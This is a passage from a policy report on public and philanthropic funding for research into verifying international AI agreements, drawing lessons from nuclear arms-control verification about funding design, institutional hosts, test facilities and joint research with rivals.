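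Philanthropies and companies also spend more on safety in general. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $1 million for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes Schmidt Sciences' own program on understanding and controlling advanced AI.

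| Funder | Subject | Amount | Duration | Meant for checks between rivals? |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Secure devices attached to AI chips | $4.1 million | Not stated | Yes, among other uses |
| Longview Philanthropy | Security mechanisms in hardware | $2–10 million expected | Not stated | Partly |
| ARIA | Scaling Trust | £100,000–£3 million per grant | 3–18 months | No |
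| ARIA | Mathematics for Safe AI projects | Up to £500,000 each | Not stated | No, though one concerns hardware |
| ARIA | Privacy-preserving safety checks | Not stated | 18 months | Not specifically |
| AI Security Institute and partners | Alignment Project | £27 million | Not stated | No |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | Safety of interacting AI agents | Up to $10 million | Not stated | No |
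| Schmidt Sciences | Understanding and controlling advanced AI | Not stated | Not stated | No |

The amounts in this column don't add up to a meaningful total, since some are for single grants and others for whole programs. But the Alignment Project's funding alone exceeds Milton's upper estimate of total spending on AI verification.

The leading AI companies have so far offered more encouragement than money. When more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for verification tools in July 2026, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Milton says OpenAI and Anthropic have expressed interest in verification.

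### American agencies, including NNSA

Most US government work on the safety of advanced AI concerns the models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models and develops standards. An agency needs the same skills to judge whether a declared model has passed its tests, but it needs different skills to find out whether a foreign government has declared all its models.

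Baker and colleagues mention DARPA, which ran Project Vela in the 1960s, as a possible future funder of AI verification. The National Science Foundation funds university research on computer security, which they consider the most useful background for AI verification. But several security experts told them that AI verification involves unusual threats. Security research usually assumes that someone, such as the chip designer or the cloud company, is honest. Under an international agreement, a government might order all of them to cheat together.

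NNSA and the national laboratories already do some work on AI risks. The Department of Energy uses test beds at the laboratories to red-team AI models, which means experts try to make the models do something dangerous. The test beds can hold sensitive data, and other agencies can use them. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with NNSA to develop a classifier that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in early tests.

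This work is meant to stop AI from helping people build nuclear weapons, not to check whether a country is obeying an AI agreement. Still, it gives NNSA experience that inspectors of AI would need. A serious test of a model's nuclear knowledge may involve classified information, and NNSA employs people who are allowed to write the questions and know the answers.

NNSA has a smaller role in controlling exports of AI chips. NPAC reviews export licenses for nuclear and other sensitive technology, but the Commerce Department administers the chip controls. The House committee suggested that NNSA share its knowledge of tamper-resistant hardware with makers of AI equipment, which is closer to verification. Baker and colleagues list a tamper-proof server as an unsolved problem, and NNSA's laboratories have worked on seals and sealed instruments for decades.

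In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) call for AI researchers and arms-control specialists to work together on verification. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory but write in a personal capacity.

### Proposals for more money

In September 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for international AI safety and verification funds. Governments, philanthropies and companies would pay into the funds, which would eventually grow to a significant share of global AI research spending. Part of the money would go to verification methods that protect private information. Judging by Milton's estimate, nothing on that scale existed two years later.

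*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees dated July 28, 2026, had 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Simon Willison. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) noted that some experts would like a deal with China similar to nuclear arms control. The letter matters for funding because people who would be subject to verification are asking for it. The nuclear laboratories never had such willing subjects. However, support from individual employees does not commit their companies to opening their data centers.

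In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body could tell AI verification researchers what its inspectors need, as the IAEA does for safeguards research.

Milton's proposals are the most specific. He wants the AI Security Institute to start a verification team, fund outside groups and review existing pilots, and he thinks a single £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. He also wants governments and companies to hold joint experiments in 2027, modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Britain ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites around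 the same time, and Milton suggests doing something similar at government computing centers. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* makes a similar case for Australia.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026) considers how American and Chinese researchers could develop methods that both countries trust. This could be the hardest part of the research to organize, and starting early may be important. As with warhead monitors, a method that one country develops alone might have to be redesigned before the other accepts it.

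The largest American proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, has a different purpose. It recommends a new research center for the Commerce Department, with the same legal status as most national laboratories. A contractor would run the center, so it could pay more than the civil service. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the maximum salary for most government employees, and senior researchers often earn at least five times that maximum.

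A small version, with dozens of staff, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the federation points to an existing software center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up.

The laboratory would evaluate models, develop standards and advise on export controls. None of the federation's recommendations covers checking a rival's compliance with an agreement. The laboratory would have the computers and specialists to take that on later, but the work would have to compete with the department's commercial priorities. Most of DNN R&D's money already goes to unilateral monitoring rather than treaties, and a laboratory set up to promote American AI could easily develop a similar imbalance.

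### Can anyone verify limits on a general-purpose technology?

Some people doubt that arms-control methods suit AI, partly because the same AI model can write advertisements, design drugs and plan military operations, while a warhead has one purpose. Even Fujimoto and Benz, who want more research on AI arms control, think it may be too early for agreements. They cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who noted that private companies lead AI development, that software is easier to copy and hide than nuclear material, and that the technology may change during a negotiation. In the meantime, Fujimoto and Benz point to confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI research.

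They also see a difference in the evidence. INF Treaty inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, and experts on both sides could agree on what the reading meant. There is no comparable way to measure what harm an AI model might do.

Technologies with civilian uses can be verified, as IAEA inspectors have shown by monitoring uranium enrichment for decades. But the enrichment level helps inspectors tell civilian from military uses, and AI has no comparable measure. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on computing, or a maximum score on a test, may fail to capture the danger that worries governments. Inspectors could then verify that everyone was following a rule that didn't make anyone safer.

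The claim that AI has no physical footprint is weaker, at least for the largest models. These need many chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations (2025). Inspectors could track chips from the factory more easily than they could track software. This is why Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and accept that smaller projects will often escape verification.

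That boundary will move. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips three months to train today, that better methods halve the computing required every year, and that chips double in speed every two years. After four years, the same model would need

10,000 ÷ (2⁴ × 2²) ≈ 156 chips

for the same three months. The rates are invented, but the direction is not in dispute. Baker and colleagues therefore don't expect verification to keep any particular ability out of reach forever. It could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defenses before many others can build them. If the tools take several years to develop, part of that time will be gone before inspectors can use them.

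## What in the nuclear model is worth copying for AI verification research?

The argument for giving AI verification research standing public funding, as nuclear verification has, depends on five premises. The first four can be checked against the nuclear record, and the fifth applies them to AI.

1. Verification tools take longer to build than agreements take to negotiate.
2. If the tools are missing when governments are ready to talk, the governments can agree on less.
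3. Private funders will pay for too little of the work.
4. Steady funding produces tools that inspectors can use.
5. AI verification meets the same conditions.

If all five premises are true, a government should start funding verification research before talks begin and keep funding it if the talks fail. But each premise is true of some research and doubtful for the rest, which helps show what to copy from the nuclear model.

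### Slow tools and sudden talks

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their first two agreements on strategic weapons in less than three years, between 1969 and May 1972, as Mayhew and colleagues recount. The United States and Britain worked on a portal monitor for about twice as long without completing it. But the neutron detector for the INF Treaty took only 12 months, because Sandia's staff already knew the techniques. The first premise is therefore sound for tools that depend on solving a new problem, but weak for tools that engineers can adapt from existing ones.

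Diplomacy can also be slower than engineering. The comprehensive test ban took 38 years from the first formal talks to signature, which gave seismologists more than enough time to work out how to verify it. But for much of that period, the governments weren't close to a deal. Verification methods need to be ready while both sides are willing to agree, and that period can be short.

Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks as shocks that led to relatively quick cooperation. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed the missile crisis by ten months. If a similar shock opened a ten-month window for an AI agreement, a tool that takes six years to develop would be ready in time only if work on it had started more than five years before the shock. Even a method that takes one to two years, a range that appears in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About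 AI Development*, would be ready 2 to 14 months after the window closed if work began with the crisis.

### What negotiators can't agree on without tools

Both 1972 agreements relied entirely on each country's own satellites and other means of monitoring. They limited missile launchers and missile-defense sites, which were visible from satellites, but not warheads, which weren't. The 1963 treaty likewise did not ban underground tests, the only kind that seemed to require inspectors.

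Politics may shape arms-control verification more than the tools do. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their verification was. START I scored 58.7 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but the paper attributes the exceptions to the politics of the negotiations. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) also concludes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political.

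The scores can't settle the question, because they cover only agreements that governments made. They leave out the limits that negotiators dropped because nobody could check them. Tools can also change the politics, as when better seismology helped reduce American demands for inspections. Panda and McKeon themselves recommend preparing the technical work now, "even if the political opportunity seems unlikely".

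IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) says that for a reliable AI agreement today, governments would probably need intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. With better tools, they could limit only the most dangerous work.

Research that only makes monitoring cheaper can also be worth funding, as a mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates. In the model, two countries can sustain a pause in AI development only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperating. If the pause is worth $10 billion to one country and $4 billion to the other, the monitoring can cost at most $4 billion. The pause also becomes harder to sustain over time, because growing computing power lets a secret project catch up faster. In Gan's calibration, verified safety research by both sides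 lets the agreement last until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring lets it last until month 31.8. The exact months depend on the model's assumptions.

More monitoring does not always help. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a country that fears spying restricts access, its rival becomes less certain about compliance, and the rival asks for more access. A more powerful sensor can make this worse by revealing more about the country's laboratories. A funder should therefore fund work on both detecting violations and proving that the equipment reveals little else.

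### Money from companies and donors

A company that invented a perfect way to check compliance with a treaty would have few customers, and other countries would benefit without paying. Foundations helped pay for the Princeton and MIT warhead experiments, but they did not build anything like Project Vela's worldwide seismic network.

AI verification research has a similar problem with expensive equipment. By IFP's figures, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. That cluster could cost more than the world had spent on AI verification by August 2026. IFP estimates that barely 50 people work in the field, and calls even that optimistic.

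However, AI companies could afford many times this budget, and they have some reasons of their own to spend it. They might each accept a costly safety rule if they could confirm that their competitors were following it. IFP's example is a check that nobody is training models on dangerous virology data. Companies also sell chips with confidential computing because customers want to protect their data.

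But these products usually require trusting the chip's designer, which rival governments can't do when checking on each other, and no company can hire an intelligence agency to attack its equipment. The third premise therefore holds best for hardware that has to withstand a hostile government and for the attacks needed to test it, so public money should fund those first.

### Do steady budgets produce usable tools?

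The nuclear record supports this premise least. Only 17 of the 91 projects in GAO's sample were in use, and decades of research on verifying warheads has not produced a method that treaty inspectors are allowed to use. The enrichment monitor did better because a user was waiting for it.

Practical experience with verification seems to matter as much as research. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones. The paper recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system that governments can expand quickly, so some of the funding for AI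 verification should pay for putting early systems into use.

The INF detector also suggests that steady funding is easier to justify for keeping skilled people than for producing devices.

Public funding can also be unsteady. In July 2026, the White House's senior science adviser said that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A new AI verification program would compete for a share of that smaller total.

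### A target that moves

AI and nuclear verification have a good deal in common. In both, inspectors have to protect secrets, account for equipment that also has civilian uses, and expect a government to put great effort into cheating.

AI technology is much less stable than nuclear technology, though. Uranium-235 emits the same gamma rays it did in 1959, so an old detector can still be useful. IFP reports that the efficiency of AI training may be improving at least tenfold each year, so a limit on computing and any equipment designed around it could be out of date within a year or two.

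Some results should stay useful for longer, because inspectors will probably always need to know whether someone has opened a sealed box, or whether a sample of calculations gives the declared result. AI researchers can also work faster than nuclear ones, since most of their experiments require chips and software rather than plutonium. Standing funding therefore makes more sense for people, test facilities and basic security methods than for devices built and stored for a future treaty.

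### A second mission

NNSA's research budget survives without treaties because the government always wants to know about foreign nuclear programs. An AI program could be similarly protected if its work were useful without an agreement. Such work could help confirm where exported chips are, protect model weights from theft, or let companies prove claims to one another. IFP chose its recommendations partly because they would be useful even if automated AI research turned out not to be very risky.

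Project Vela, which IFP cites as a precedent for a DARPA program on AI verification, began four years before the 1963 test ban, although IFP describes it as a project to verify Soviet compliance with that treaty. Its practical value for watching Soviet tests helped keep the research going after the treaty was signed. Vela is therefore a better precedent for giving AI verification research a second purpose, besides verifying a treaty, than for waiting to start the research until a treaty exists.

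The risk is that the second mission takes most of the money, as it has at NNSA, where at most an eighth of the combined research budget went to the two lines closest to arms control. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year, mostly for work other than verification. An eighth of $84 million would be $10.5 million, a large increase for such a small field but too little for an ideal prototyping cluster.

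The choice of second mission matters too. IFP also recommends that intelligence agencies learn to monitor foreign data centers without the other country's consent. This could help inspectors find hidden data centers, but secret collection methods are of little use in developing equipment that both sides have to examine. Commercial uses are closer to verification, because a device that protects a company's secrets from its competitors has some of the same requirements.

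Congress could limit the displacement by giving treaty work its own budget line and requiring the agency to report what it spent on that work. NNSA's treaty work no longer has its own budget line.

### Test facilities and prizes

Shared test facilities are among the easiest parts of the nuclear model to copy. An AI test bed could work like the one at Oak Ridge. Researchers would infer from power use or network traffic what a cluster had been doing, and the operator would then reveal the answer.

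The Lowy Institute suggests that Australia offer working data centers for AI verification research. The country has 160, with 90 more in development. Early research indicates that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing, and new data centers could include the monitoring equipment from the start.

IFP proposes a competition that goes beyond most nuclear test beds. Each team would get a small cluster, drawing less than a megawatt, and run real AI work on it. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their computers. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one.

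Smaller prizes would suit problems with a clear answer, such as identifying AI training from power readings. The sponsor pays only if someone succeeds, but entrants cover their own costs. Prizes would work less well for tamper-proof enclosures, because nobody can prove that an enclosure has no undiscovered weakness.

### Training people who may leave

NNSA's consortia are a useful model for training, but new graduates in AI verification would be more tempted by other jobs than most nuclear engineers are. If a program trained 20 people a year and four-fifths of them joined AI companies to do other work, the field would gain 20 people in five years instead of 100.

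Those who leave would still be of some use, since companies will need staff who understand verification if they have to install it. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an AI Frontier Science Fellowship to supply technical staff more generally, and a few of its places could go to verification. Whoever runs the training should track both graduates and unsuccessful applicants from the first year, because otherwise the training will be as hard to judge as NNSA's program.

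Diplomats also need training, which is cheap. Mayhew and colleagues ran a three-day workshop for 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers, who practiced negotiating the verification of nuclear warheads. A similar exercise on data centers could both train diplomats and help researchers learn which methods negotiators find acceptable.

### Someone to finish the tools

IFP says no organization has a mandate to have AI verification tools ready if governments suddenly need them. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry. The consortium would decide which claims to verify and by when, give grants, run test facilities and coordinate a pilot data center with verification built in. Philanthropies could run it without the government, but IFP thinks government leadership may be necessary to get the leading companies to work together closely.

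This is a sensible response to a gap that has also held back warhead verification. But a consortium cannot adopt every tool itself, because chip manufacturers would have to build some features into their chips and an inspection body would have to accept the others. The funder should involve both in setting the requirements early, and should reserve money for the later stages.

### Where to put the program

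Researchers have proposed several hosts for AI verification work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicatedverification project inside a Department of Energy national laboratory, with a defense contract to bring in expertise from Nvidia. IFP prefers CAISI as the government's lead. The Federation of American Scientists wants a new federally funded research center, and discusses a foundation that could raise private money for CAISI's parent agency.

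| Host | Main advantages | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | Can do classified work; knows how to make and attack sealed equipment | Rivals may distrust a weapons laboratory; less contact with AI companies |
| CAISI | Works with AI companies; develops standards | Government hiring and pay rules; small |
| New federally funded research center | Can pay more; can keep a team together | About 18 months to set up; may drift into other work |
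| Universities | Publish openly; train students | Can't afford large clusters; little access to classified attack methods |
| Independent institute | Can work with several countries and companies | Depends on donors; has no authority over companies |

Experience at existing research centers suggests that sponsors can also oversee them too closely. Experts consulted by the Institute for Defense Analyses thought the best sponsors set the objectives and let the laboratory choose the projects. The Department of Energy has increased its oversight of its centers, leading to complaints about micromanagement.

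Dividing the work among several institutions seems better than giving it all to one. CAISI could set the objectives and deal with companies, national laboratories could test the equipment by attacking it, and universities and independent institutes could develop and publish methods. But the nuclear agencies also divided the work, and no office was responsible for long-term needs. So one organization would have to keep a list of unsolved problems and control enough money to fund work on them.

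### A five-year award that began in December 2021

Suppose a government gave a university a five-year award in December 2021 and fixed the research topics at the start. When ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022, the award would still have had four years to run on topics chosen before its release.

The table shows how long researchers would have waited for a scheduled chance to change topics after some important developments. In the staged versions, reviews happen either every December or every June and December.

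| Development | Date | Fixed topics | Yearly review | Six-month review |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First broad US controls on AI chip exports to China | October 2022 | 50 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 48 months | Days | Days |
| OpenAI's first reasoning model | September 2024 | 27 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek's R1 model | January 2025 | 23 months | 11 months | 5 months |

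Reasoning models can gain abilities by using more computation when they answer a question. Daley notes that monitoring only large training runs could therefore miss important progress. An award from 2021 would probably not have covered this problem.

If new topics appear at random times, the average wait is half the time between reviews: 30 months with fixed topics, 6 months with yearly reviews and 3 months with six-month reviews. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. During a wait of *w* months, it would therefore grow by a factor of

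2^(*w*/7)

This gives about 20 for the fixed award, 1.8 for yearly reviews and 1.3 for six-month reviews. Most of the improvement comes from moving from a fixed award to yearly reviews.

Reviews also take time. If each requires two weeks of preparation, four yearly reviews would use 3% of the five years, and nine six-month reviews would use 7%. A review can come too soon, too. In December 2022, for example, few reviewers could have known how important ChatGPT would become.

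Frequent reviews could also end good projects early. MIT's work on identifying isotopes took successive awards to produce equipment small enough to carry to an inspection. Making AI hardware tamper-proof might take as long. A better arrangement would guarantee salaries and equipment for five years and reopen only part of the research budget each year. With $5 million a year, for example, the sponsor could reserve $1.25 million for new topics. Six-month reviews would make the most sense for teams that attack verification systems, because attack methods change quickly.

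| Funding design | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year award with fixed topics | Training; slow hardware research | Can miss an important topic for years |
| Five-year award with some money reopened yearly | Most university and laboratory research | Sponsor needs up-to-date technical knowledge |
| Grant of 3–18 months | Quick experiments and prototypes | Hard to recruit and keep people |
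| Small prize | Well-defined problems | Entrants pay their own costs |
| Competition between teams that cheat and teams that detect | Testing complete systems | Needs expensive clusters |

### Research that depends on companies

The US government owns its warheads and the laboratories that study them, so it can give researchers access without asking a private company. Companies own most of the chips and models that AI verification researchers need, and employ most of the experts. IFP wants companies to donate hardware for test facilities. This would save public money, but a donor could withdraw its machines or restrict the experiments.

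A government could reduce that risk by buying at least one cluster itself and signing multiyear agreements for the rest. The agreements should let researchers publish unfavorable results, after a short delay if the company needs time to fix a security flaw.

Researchers may not always need to see companies' secrets. In its account of the demonstration by OpenMined and its partners, Lawfare points out that an inspector might remember something confidential, but everyone can check that a program keeps only the information it needs. Governments could pay companies to take part in more demanding versions of the demonstration, in which outsiders try to make the program leak confidential information.

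### When to do research with a rival

Joint research is slower to organize than national research, but it can avoid having to redesign a device that the rival won't accept.

Suppose one country could build a device alone in three years, with a 60% chance that its rival would then demand changes taking another two years. The average time would be

3 + (0.6 × 2) = 4.2 years

A joint project would save time on average if it took less than 4.2 years, which is 40% longer than working alone. These figures rest on invented probabilities. Working alone is better if the rival is unlikely to object or if its government keeps delaying the joint project.

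The case for joint work is strongest where both sides must trust the same equipment. Daley recommends that they test it together before their governments settle on negotiating positions, possibly starting with separate national exercises or unofficial meetings. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, but Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles.

The United States and China might be able to organize this through the dialogue on AI that they agreed to hold in September 2026. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua reported that the two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (*Urgent*, 2026). Neither announcement mentioned verification research. IFP suggests using the dialogue to discuss which methods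 each country would accept, so that both can account for this in their research. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts.

Some of the work should stay secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification research could become a guide to evading the rules. Joint projects could also teach a rival how to secure its own chips. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details so that others can test the methods, and keeping the rest confidential. Both countries could pay for designing and testing the shared equipment, while each pays separately for its intelligence work and its most sensitive attack methods.

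A third country could provide the site. The Lowy Institute argues that a verifier with its own leading AI companies might go easy on them or use inspections to learn their rivals' methods. Australia has no such companies, although the institute admits that China would not see it as fully neutral because of its alliance with the United States.

### Who decides what counts as verifiable?

Companies could influence the research by choosing what to help with. A company that lends a computing cluster might support work on verifying claims it can easily meet, such as having run a particular safety test, and show less interest in work on whether the test is any good. After several years, researchers would have working tools for the easy claims, and the harder ones might seem impossible to verify.

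AI safety testing already has a similar problem. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that safety claims still rely on tests that companies produce themselves or buy from firms they choose. It proposes an independent organization to fund and accredit evaluators. A similar body could collect money from companies for verification research without letting them choose the researchers.

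Opponents of an agreement could also fund research selectively. In the 1960s, critics of a test ban emphasized the conditions that would make an explosion easiest to hide. Daley expects people to do the same with AI, presenting every hypothetical way to cheat as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Supporters could make the opposite mistake and test verification methods only against weak attacks.

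Independent reviewers are hard to find in a field of about 50 people, even when everyone means well. In its report, IFP thanks Baker, who led the best-known study of AI verification, and Milton, whose company builds verification systems. Their advice was probably useful, but the same few people may set the agenda, review proposals and do the research, as has happened at the nuclear laboratories.

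Daley recommends that researchers disclose their funding, agree in advance on how an opponent might attack, and have independent teams repeat the tests. Results should include a range of uncertainty. A funder could reserve perhaps a tenth of its budget to pay computer-security researchers with no stake in the method to run these repeat tests. Some will need several months to learn the field, so the grants should cover that time.
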